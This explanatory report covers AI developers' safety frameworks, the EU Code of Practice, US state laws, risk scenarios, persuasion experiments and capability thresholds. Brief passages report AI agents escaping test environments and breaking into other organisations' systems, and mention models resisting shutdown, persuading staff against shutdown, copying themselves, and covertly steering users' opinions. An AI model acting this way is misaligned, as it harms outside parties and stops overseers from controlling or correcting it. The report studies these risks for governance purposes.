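# Safety and security frameworks for developers of general-purpose AI: identifying risks, setting thresholds and collecting evidence

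## What a safety and security framework is and who must have one

A safety and security framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI explains how it will identify severe risks from its models, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model exceeds that limit. These risks include an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design, or a model that its developer can no longer shut down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all serve much the same purpose.

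A framework covers all of a developer's advanced models, including those it has yet to train, while a model report covers only one. Developers publish these reports at launch, usually under the name "system card", and in the EU many of them also send the regulator a fuller version, the Model Report. Suppose a framework allows a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen to be sold only behind filters that block such requests. In the report on a new model, the developer then gives the test results, states whether the model can guide a beginner, and argues that the filters hold. A developer should decide what would count as a bad result before it has a finished product and a launch date, because by then it has a strong incentive to find its own test results reassuring.

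Most of the rules in a framework depend on thresholds. A threshold is a specified level of capability or risk at which the developer must take further action. Companies also use the terms tiers, critical capability levels, or High and Critical capabilities. The further action is usually to apply safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as filters, training the model to refuse harmful requests, limits on access and monitoring. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) or what effects it has. The residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and the developer must finally decide whether to accept it.

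### From company policies to law

The first frameworks were voluntary. In 2023 the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers should make their models more capable only as fast as their protective measures allowed. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Each company could revise its document at will, and both have since done so.

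In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, to define the thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models (models that can competently do a wide range of tasks) began to apply on 2 August 2025. To help companies meet those rules, the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people and organisations took part. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security (hereafter "the Code"), gives the most detailed public description of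 what a framework should contain. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code is tied to legislation that a regulator can enforce, as the think tank interface (2025) observed. California passed the first American state law on frameworks in September 2025.

The US federal government still relies on promises from developers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

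### What the Code is in law

The binding text is Article 55 of the AI Act, which does not use the word "framework". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts the Act and the Code online, reproduces it as *Article 55*. The article gives the provider of a model "with systemic risk" four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

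In EU law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across society that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duties for these models apply wherever the provider is based, if the model reaches the EU market. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these.

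That compute figure is a crude measure, as the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code acknowledged. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, most of them nowhere near the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the figure, add criteria based on capability, or give providers a fast way to contest the presumption. If the Commission does none of this, many smaller companies will have to follow a procedure designed for a handful of very large ones.

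The Code is one voluntary way to show compliance with Article 55. The European Commission maintains that it does not create new obligations or extend existing ones. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act; only a formal European standard would do that. In practice, signatories benefit because the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, instead of asking them to prove compliance from first principles.

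A company that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act. The European Commission expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories may withdraw at any time. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Code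 covers most of the leading American developers and none of the leading Chinese ones, but the Act binds any developer that places a sufficiently capable model on the EU market.

### The cycle of assessment

A signatory's main task is to carry out a full risk assessment, which has four steps.

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model may pose. Four are compulsory for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also search for others, and for each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
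2. Analyse each risk. The developer collects outside information (research literature, records of past incidents, forecasts), runs model evaluations, models the path from the AI to the harm, and estimates how probable and how severe that harm would be.
3. Judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The developer compares its findings with criteria it has set in its framework. It leaves a safety margin, a distance between the assessed risk and the limit, in case the tests missed something or the model later improves.
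4. If the risk is not acceptable, add safeguards or tighter security and return to step 1.

The developer completes this process at least once before it places a model on the market. It repeats the process when the reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, or when the ways people use the model or build it into other systems change materially. It does not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still sound. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated, and gathers evidence from the model's use, which the Code calls post-market monitoring. A worrying result from either can lead to a deeper assessment.

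A signatory may continue developing a model, use it internally or sell it only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, so each developer must set its own limit, describe and justify it, and keep to it. Two companies could therefore follow the Code faithfully and accept quite different levels of risk. The Code does standardise the procedure and the record, which gives a regulator something specific to dispute.

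### What goes into a framework

The contents of the document itself are the subject of Measure 1.1. It calls for a high-level description of how the developer assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including measures it has planned but not yet introduced, and then for seven more specific things:

- The trigger points at which the developer will run its lighter tests. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or in the tools it can reach.
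- The thresholds and other criteria for deciding whether risk is acceptable, with a justification. For the four compulsory risks the developer must use thresholds. They must be measurable, they must refer to capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond anything the model has reached.
- The safeguards and security measures that the developer would need at each threshold, in outline.
- For each risk with thresholds, an estimate of when the developer will have a model that passes the highest one its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and developers may draw on forecasts they have made together. It must come with its assumptions and uncertainties.
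- Whether outside actors, governments included, have a say in the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process. The findings of independent external evaluators do not count here, because the Code deals with them elsewhere.
- Who in the company is responsible for what.
- How the developer will update the framework, and how it decides that a new version is final.

The item on forecasts is the least familiar and perhaps the most useful. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft by a state's intelligence service, can take a long time to build, so a developer that waits until its model crosses the threshold starts too late. Committing to an estimate of when the model will cross it gives the developer and the AI Office a date to work towards.

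The Code divides responsibility for risk among four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, the people who run an activity are responsible for its risk, a second group supports and monitors them, a third independently checks whether this works, and the company's governing bodies oversee the whole arrangement. Banks have divided the work in a similar way for years. The Commission's report identifies this division of responsibility as the part of the Code's governance commitment that most needs clarification, and offers a checklist for it.

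A framework must also be "state-of-the-art" and remain so. If one developer finds a better method, a framework that was adequate last year may no longer be. The developer reviews its framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it is failing to follow it. That reason could be a serious incident or a near miss, an event in which a model could have contributed to serious harm but did not. The review assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it, and gives reasons for any lapse. Every new version has a number, a date and a changelog.

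The deadlines run from the moment a developer knows that a model will count as one with systemic risk. The developer then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. It must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming the framework. A developer that learned on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model would pass 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and confirm the framework by 12 April. If it confirmed the framework on 12 April, the AI Office would have the document by 19 April and the model could go on sale from 26 April, or earlier if the developer confirmed the framework sooner.

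The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a published summary omits something, readers cannot tell whether the full framework omits it too.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these rules. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

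According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission may demand documents and information from providers. It may evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when a provider's information is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on these models, giving deficient information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure it has requested.

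Other parties can prompt the use of these powers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

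According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's first choice remains "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it uses its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The first hard case began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

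The dispute is about how far the Act applies to models before their release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Code, signatories manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Commission says the Code cannot extend the Act. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the parts of a framework that deal with unreleased models depend, in Europe, largely on developers keeping their promises.

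### Three American state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are more direct than the EU's. They explicitly require large developers to publish a framework and do not allow them to choose another method. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two later laws.

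| Law | Who falls under it | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
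| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state; publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus an annual independent audit | Signed July 2026; in force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

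The penalties in California and New York are small compared with Europe's. A California court can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's limit for a first violation is also $1 million. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, that is a minor expense, and the bad publicity would probably hurt more.

Under California's statute, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. The company chooses its thresholds, but it must then keep to them. This duty depends on revenue and training compute, so Meta is not exempt just because it refused to sign the Code.

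### Why some developers keep two documents

A developer has to write a framework differently once it has legal force, and OpenAI responded by writing a second document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. The older Preparedness Framework stays in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law demands, and said the new document focuses on specific regulatory obligations.

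OpenAI's governance framework applies to models that fall under the American or European legal definitions. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that closely follow the Californian statute. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, can define catastrophic risk in OpenAI's own way and does not depend on any legal compute threshold. The governance framework also names OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU as the entities responsible for compliance. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for European purposes.

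The governance framework follows the Code's order closely but has some gaps when compared with Measure 1.1. It has tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which is also one of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with the problem better than testing before release. The framework also has no forecast of when a model will reach the next tier. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may contain both the manipulation tiers and the forecast.

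Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. It states that its Responsible Scaling Policy is not a full compliance document, and in December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and as a statement of what good practice should be, even where regulation differs.

There is a sensible case for keeping the two documents separate, since legal definitions vary between jurisdictions and change on a legislature's timetable, while a company may want to revise its own methods after every new model. A single document written to satisfy California, the EU and the company's researchers would be hard to read and harder to amend. But because a developer can face a fine for breaking its compliance document, it has an incentive to include only promises it is confident it can keep,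 and to put the ambitious ones in the voluntary document, which it can revise without anyone's approval. Anyone who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do therefore needs to read both and check which one contains a given promise.

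## Identifying the risks and how each could happen

A developer can test only for risks it has thought of, so identifying risks, the first step of the assessment, limits all the later ones. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer lists systemic risks (Measure 2.1) and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm (Measure 2.2).

### From a long list to a short one

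The developer starts from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer must draw on the examples in Appendix 1 of the Code, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, discrimination, harm to the environment and animals, threats to democratic processes, and concentration of power.

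Next the developer checks whether each candidate risk has three essential characteristics, all taken from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six other features strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic: it grows with the model's capability, grows with the number of users, can take effect faster than safeguards can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage.

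The developer also looks at where the risk comes from. The Code lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities (such as long-range planning), 10 propensities (such as making things up) and 13 factors in the model's setting (such as its access to tools or how easily someone could remove its safeguards).

Suppose a developer's long list includes two risks, biased screening of job applicants and emotional dependence on chatbots. Much weaker models can also screen applicants unfairly, so the developer could argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it. Dependence is harder to classify because it grows with the number of users and perhaps with the model's social skill, but people have also become attached to simple chatbots. In cases of doubt, the Code tells developers to consider how probable and severe the harm is, and two honest developers could still disagree. The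 developer must describe in its Model Report how it selected the risks, so the AI Office can at least question an omission.

Whatever this process yields, the developer adds the four compulsory risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, from accidents as well as attacks.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
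- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, and the Code is most concerned with long conversations and with influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

### What a developer can learn before testing

Much of the evidence for the list exists before anyone tests the model. The Code calls it "model-independent information", and Measure 3.1 suggests eight ways to gather it. Web searches and literature reviews show which harms researchers already consider possible. Incident databases show what has gone wrong before, but they don't help identify harms without precedent. Forecasts of computing power and algorithmic efficiency partly fill that gap. Under the Code, developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks, so the list can include risks that no model poses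 yet.

Market analysis covers what rival models can do. If a competitor already sells a model of similar ability, the way people misuse it is a good guide to how they will misuse the new one. A review of the training data may reveal that someone has tampered with it. Expert interviews and panels can supply unpublished knowledge, such as which parts of a criminal operation are hardest to staff. Finally, the developer can interview or survey the public and consult communities to learn how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

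The developer combines all this with what it knows about its own and similar models, including past incidents and near misses, and with any warnings from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

Companies describe their own sources more briefly. OpenAI lists internal research, academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions internal lists of risks, internal expertise and relevant outside research. Neither company mentions consulting the people its models affect, and a company that asks only specialists will tend to find the risks specialists already study.

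### A scenario from actor to harm

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires scenarios for each risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail, and leaves the rest to the developer. Later steps in the Code depend on these scenarios. For example, testers trying to draw out a model's full ability must be at least as skilled at doing so as the attackers in the scenario. A developer that imagines only unskilled attackers can therefore run weak tests and still comply with the Code.

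Few companies publish their scenarios, but Meta does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Meta's scenarios, in which AI carries out an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network for a purpose such as ransom. The table below works through a similar case, in which a criminal group uses a model to extort money from organisations.

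| Step | What would have to be true | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | A group of modest skill lives by extortion and would use AI to reach more victims | Police and incident records; interviews with investigators |
| Access | The group can obtain a capable model, through an ordinary account, a stolen copy or a free download | Records of accounts closed for misuse; security reviews; a survey of rival models |
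| Useful help | The model does work that the group could not do with other tools, or not in that volume | Model evaluations; trials that compare people with and without the model |
| Failed safeguards | The model complies, and monitoring misses the group or catches it too late | Attempts by testers to get round the safeguards; the time it took to notice past misuse |
| More attacks | Technical work was what held the group back, and not, say, a shortage of people to negotiate with victims | Case histories; expert panels |
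| Failed defences | Victims cannot block the attacks or restore their services quickly | Industry surveys; recovery times after earlier attacks |
| Large-scale harm | Many victims fall at once, or one on which many others depend, such as a payments company | Studies of shared suppliers; losses from past outages |

Tests of the model provide evidence mainly about the third and fourth steps. For most of the other steps, the developer needs evidence from outside the model, which is why the Code has the developer gather so much of it before testing.

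The evidence for the third step is strong. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At that level a model can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An extortion group could manage with a less capable model, because it makes its money by attacking many victims. Its needs match the middle tier of OpenAI's governance framework fairly well. A model in that tier gives small organisations substantial help by removing the bottlenecks to larger operations. Whether the scenario happens now depends mostly on access to such models, safeguards and the victims' defences.

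If the developer can show that one step would not happen, it can rule out this scenario, but the same risk may still arise in other ways. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from their tests and broke into other organisations' systems without a criminal starting the attacks. A developer whose cyber scenarios all began with a human attacker would have missed that possibility. Once the developer has a reasonable set of scenarios, it can estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

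### The dispute over manipulation

Developers broadly agree that cyber attacks and biological weapons belong on the list. They disagree about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the company dropped it in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
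- evaluations can measure the capability;
- the harm is severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021;
- the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would continue to prohibit political manipulation and investigate influence operations. Persuasion is also missing from the framework's second list, which covers risks that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve research. The newsletter writer thezvi found this omission unacceptable in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion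 as a broader societal and regulatory matter, or handle it through its usage rules.

In September 2025, Google added a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls this threshold exploratory, and OpenAI uses the same word for its whole approach to manipulation.

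The Code lets a developer use criteria other than tiers for a risk it has identified itself, if tiers do not suit that risk, but requires tiers for the four compulsory risks. OpenAI makes the required estimates of probability and severity for three of the four, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach for the fourth, manipulation. On a plain reading, this falls short of what OpenAI agreed to when it signed the Code.

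#### How persuasive the models are

Two experiments from 2026 help show how serious the risk is. The first, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured how well AI persuades people who have agreed to a conversation. It consisted of four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group, which chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

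In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted people's views by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. After coaching with the same AI, the debaters reached 9.7. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

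In the fourth study, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about politics, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

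The second experiment measured the effect of arguments that users hadn't asked for. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

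Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert effect was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance, and the open effect was 21 points. Most of the covert effort never reached its targets. Even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics about the economy, 40% of the group never saw an argument about basic income. Those who did see one changed their opinions only slightly more, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

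The two results are compatible. Both experiments found that a model is very persuasive once a real conversation about the subject begins, and the second found that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Their rarity is reassuring about one scenario, in which an AI company secretly biases its chatbot before an election. But the reassurance is limited even there, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and deliberately kept the persuasion mild.

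The finding is much less reassuring when the persuader chooses the target, as with a fraudster, a campaign that texts voters, or a model that tries to talk an employee out of shutting it down, because reaching the target is not the obstacle in those cases. Neither experiment tested sustained pressure on one official with an important decision to make, although the Code's definition expressly covers such pressure.

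#### Monitoring or testing

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it, and the argument has some merit. An influence operation consists of many accounts, a way to distribute messages and a chosen audience, none of which exists when a developer tests a model. A single persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a foreign intelligence service. The field experiment also supports OpenAI's argument, because a test of persuasiveness alone would have greatly overestimated the covert chatbot's effect.

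However, developers can measure part of this risk before release, and some already do. Google DeepMind runs controlled experiments that compare people who use a model told to manipulate them, people who use a model without that explicit instruction, and people who use no AI. It measures how often the model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and some were clearly more persuasive than others. A developer could define a tier by how persuasive a model is in experiments like these.

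Monitoring also begins only once the model is in use. The developer sees conversations on its own service, but not what happens to the text afterwards, and it sees very little of how people use a model they can download. If the developer is the one manipulating users, its monitoring doesn't protect them. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch this, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers. They recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how persuasive it is. OpenAI's argument is a good reason to use monitoring alongside testing rather than in place of it.

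### How risks go missing

The dispute over manipulation is one example of a wider weakness in how the frameworks identify risks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32%. The researchers read only the published frameworks, so the scores may understate what the companies do internally. Several of the frameworks have since been revised.

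A common fault is working from a fixed list of risks. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. The Code may make this worse, because companies may consider only the four risks it makes compulsory. OpenAI's governance framework names those four. Google's list is similar, but has research automation and misaligned models in place of loss of control. Neither public document names a risk beyond these areas, although the Code's long list of examples includes many candidates.

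Companies also leave out risks because they are hard to measure. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models copying themselves because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it considered the research on them still immature. The Code takes the opposite approach, applying the precautionary principle particularly where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. OpenAI's criteria can have a similar effect to Cohere's, since a harm that builds up slowly, one person at a time, may fail the tests for measurability and immediate harm however large it eventually becomes. Companies need some filter because they cannot set thresholds for every risk they can imagine. But a risk that cannot yet be measured may still be large, and the difficulty of measuring it is a reason to do research on it.

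The least common practice is searching for risks that nobody has identified. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10% on this. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve committed to a process for finding them. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google promises to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe risks, but it doesn't describe how. A more useful commitment would specify who searches, how often and with what access to the model, and who must respond to what they find.

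## Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Once a developer has listed its risks and scenarios, it must set thresholds for how capable a model can become before each risk calls for stronger protection. Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these thresholds to refer to capabilities, be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

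If a threshold is defined by a capability, a developer can test for it before anyone has come to harm. If it is measurable, two people who look at the same results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. And a developer that always has a threshold ahead of it must plan the next safeguards before it needs them. OpenAI's model Astra has already reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, has the same wording as that level, so OpenAI needs a further tier to satisfy Measure 4.1 for Astra.

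Crossing a threshold usually calls for more safeguards, but some developers also set conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for 8 of the 12 policies it compares.

### Capabilities, estimated risk and outcomes

A threshold can refer to a capability, an estimated risk or an outcome. An outcome threshold is an amount of harm, such as the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage used in OpenAI's governance framework. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's draft proposal for Congress would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

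Figures like these suit a statute because courts can apply them and the public can dispute them. They cannot give early warning, since nobody can count the deaths until the harm has happened. The word "threatened" also leaves open how likely the harm must be. It could apply to a model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to 51 deaths and to a model with a one-in-a-million chance.

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, includes the probability of harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year, and a safeguard that stops half of such attacks reduces it to 5. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argued for tiers based on expected harm, each tied to specific safeguards. It argued that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

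Expected harm is closer than capability to what people care about, because it accounts for safeguards and for how many people want to cause harm. But there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate it, and a developer eager to release a model can choose favourable assumptions at several points in the calculation.

Capability thresholds avoid most of that guesswork. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice through a laboratory procedure without knowing how many terrorists there are. But the test result is the same whether the model is behind strong filters or anyone can download it. The Code lets developers add risk estimates, propensities or other measures to a capability tier, and requires them to explain how their use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

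### From a harm to a warning sign

A developer can combine all three by starting from an outcome and working back to something it can test. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows the order of the steps.

1. Choose the intolerable harm. For OpenAI, this is a rise in biological or chemical terrorism by groups other than states, using known agents.
2. Find the step that now prevents it. OpenAI's threshold implies that the obstacle is skill: people with only basic training cannot do the laboratory work or find out why an attempt failed.
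3. Describe the ability that would remove the obstacle. Here, it is the ability to give such people enough help to make a known agent.
4. Choose test results that would give a warning earlier. A model will probably answer written questions about failed experiments well before it can guide a real novice to success, so a high score on the written test is a signal to run slower and more realistic trials.

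OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, so the company also looks at other evidence, such as adversarial testing by experts and trials by outside organisations.

It is still an open question how much earlier the warning should come. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's first policy included a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well below the dangerous scale. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. It now has to justify its conclusions without a fixed buffer. The Code's safety margin serves a similar purpose and also has no set size.

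The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If the real obstacle to an attack is obtaining materials, a threshold based on expertise will be triggered at the wrong time. Anthropic's experience with autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running, shows what happens when a developer skips this step. Its first policy required stronger safeguards at a certain level of this ability, partly because the company wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level did not justify the safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing.

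### The wording of the biological thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher threshold for new ones. Which models cross these thresholds depends on small differences in how they are worded.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
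| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody, if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new one | Not stated |
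| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Design and deploy a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

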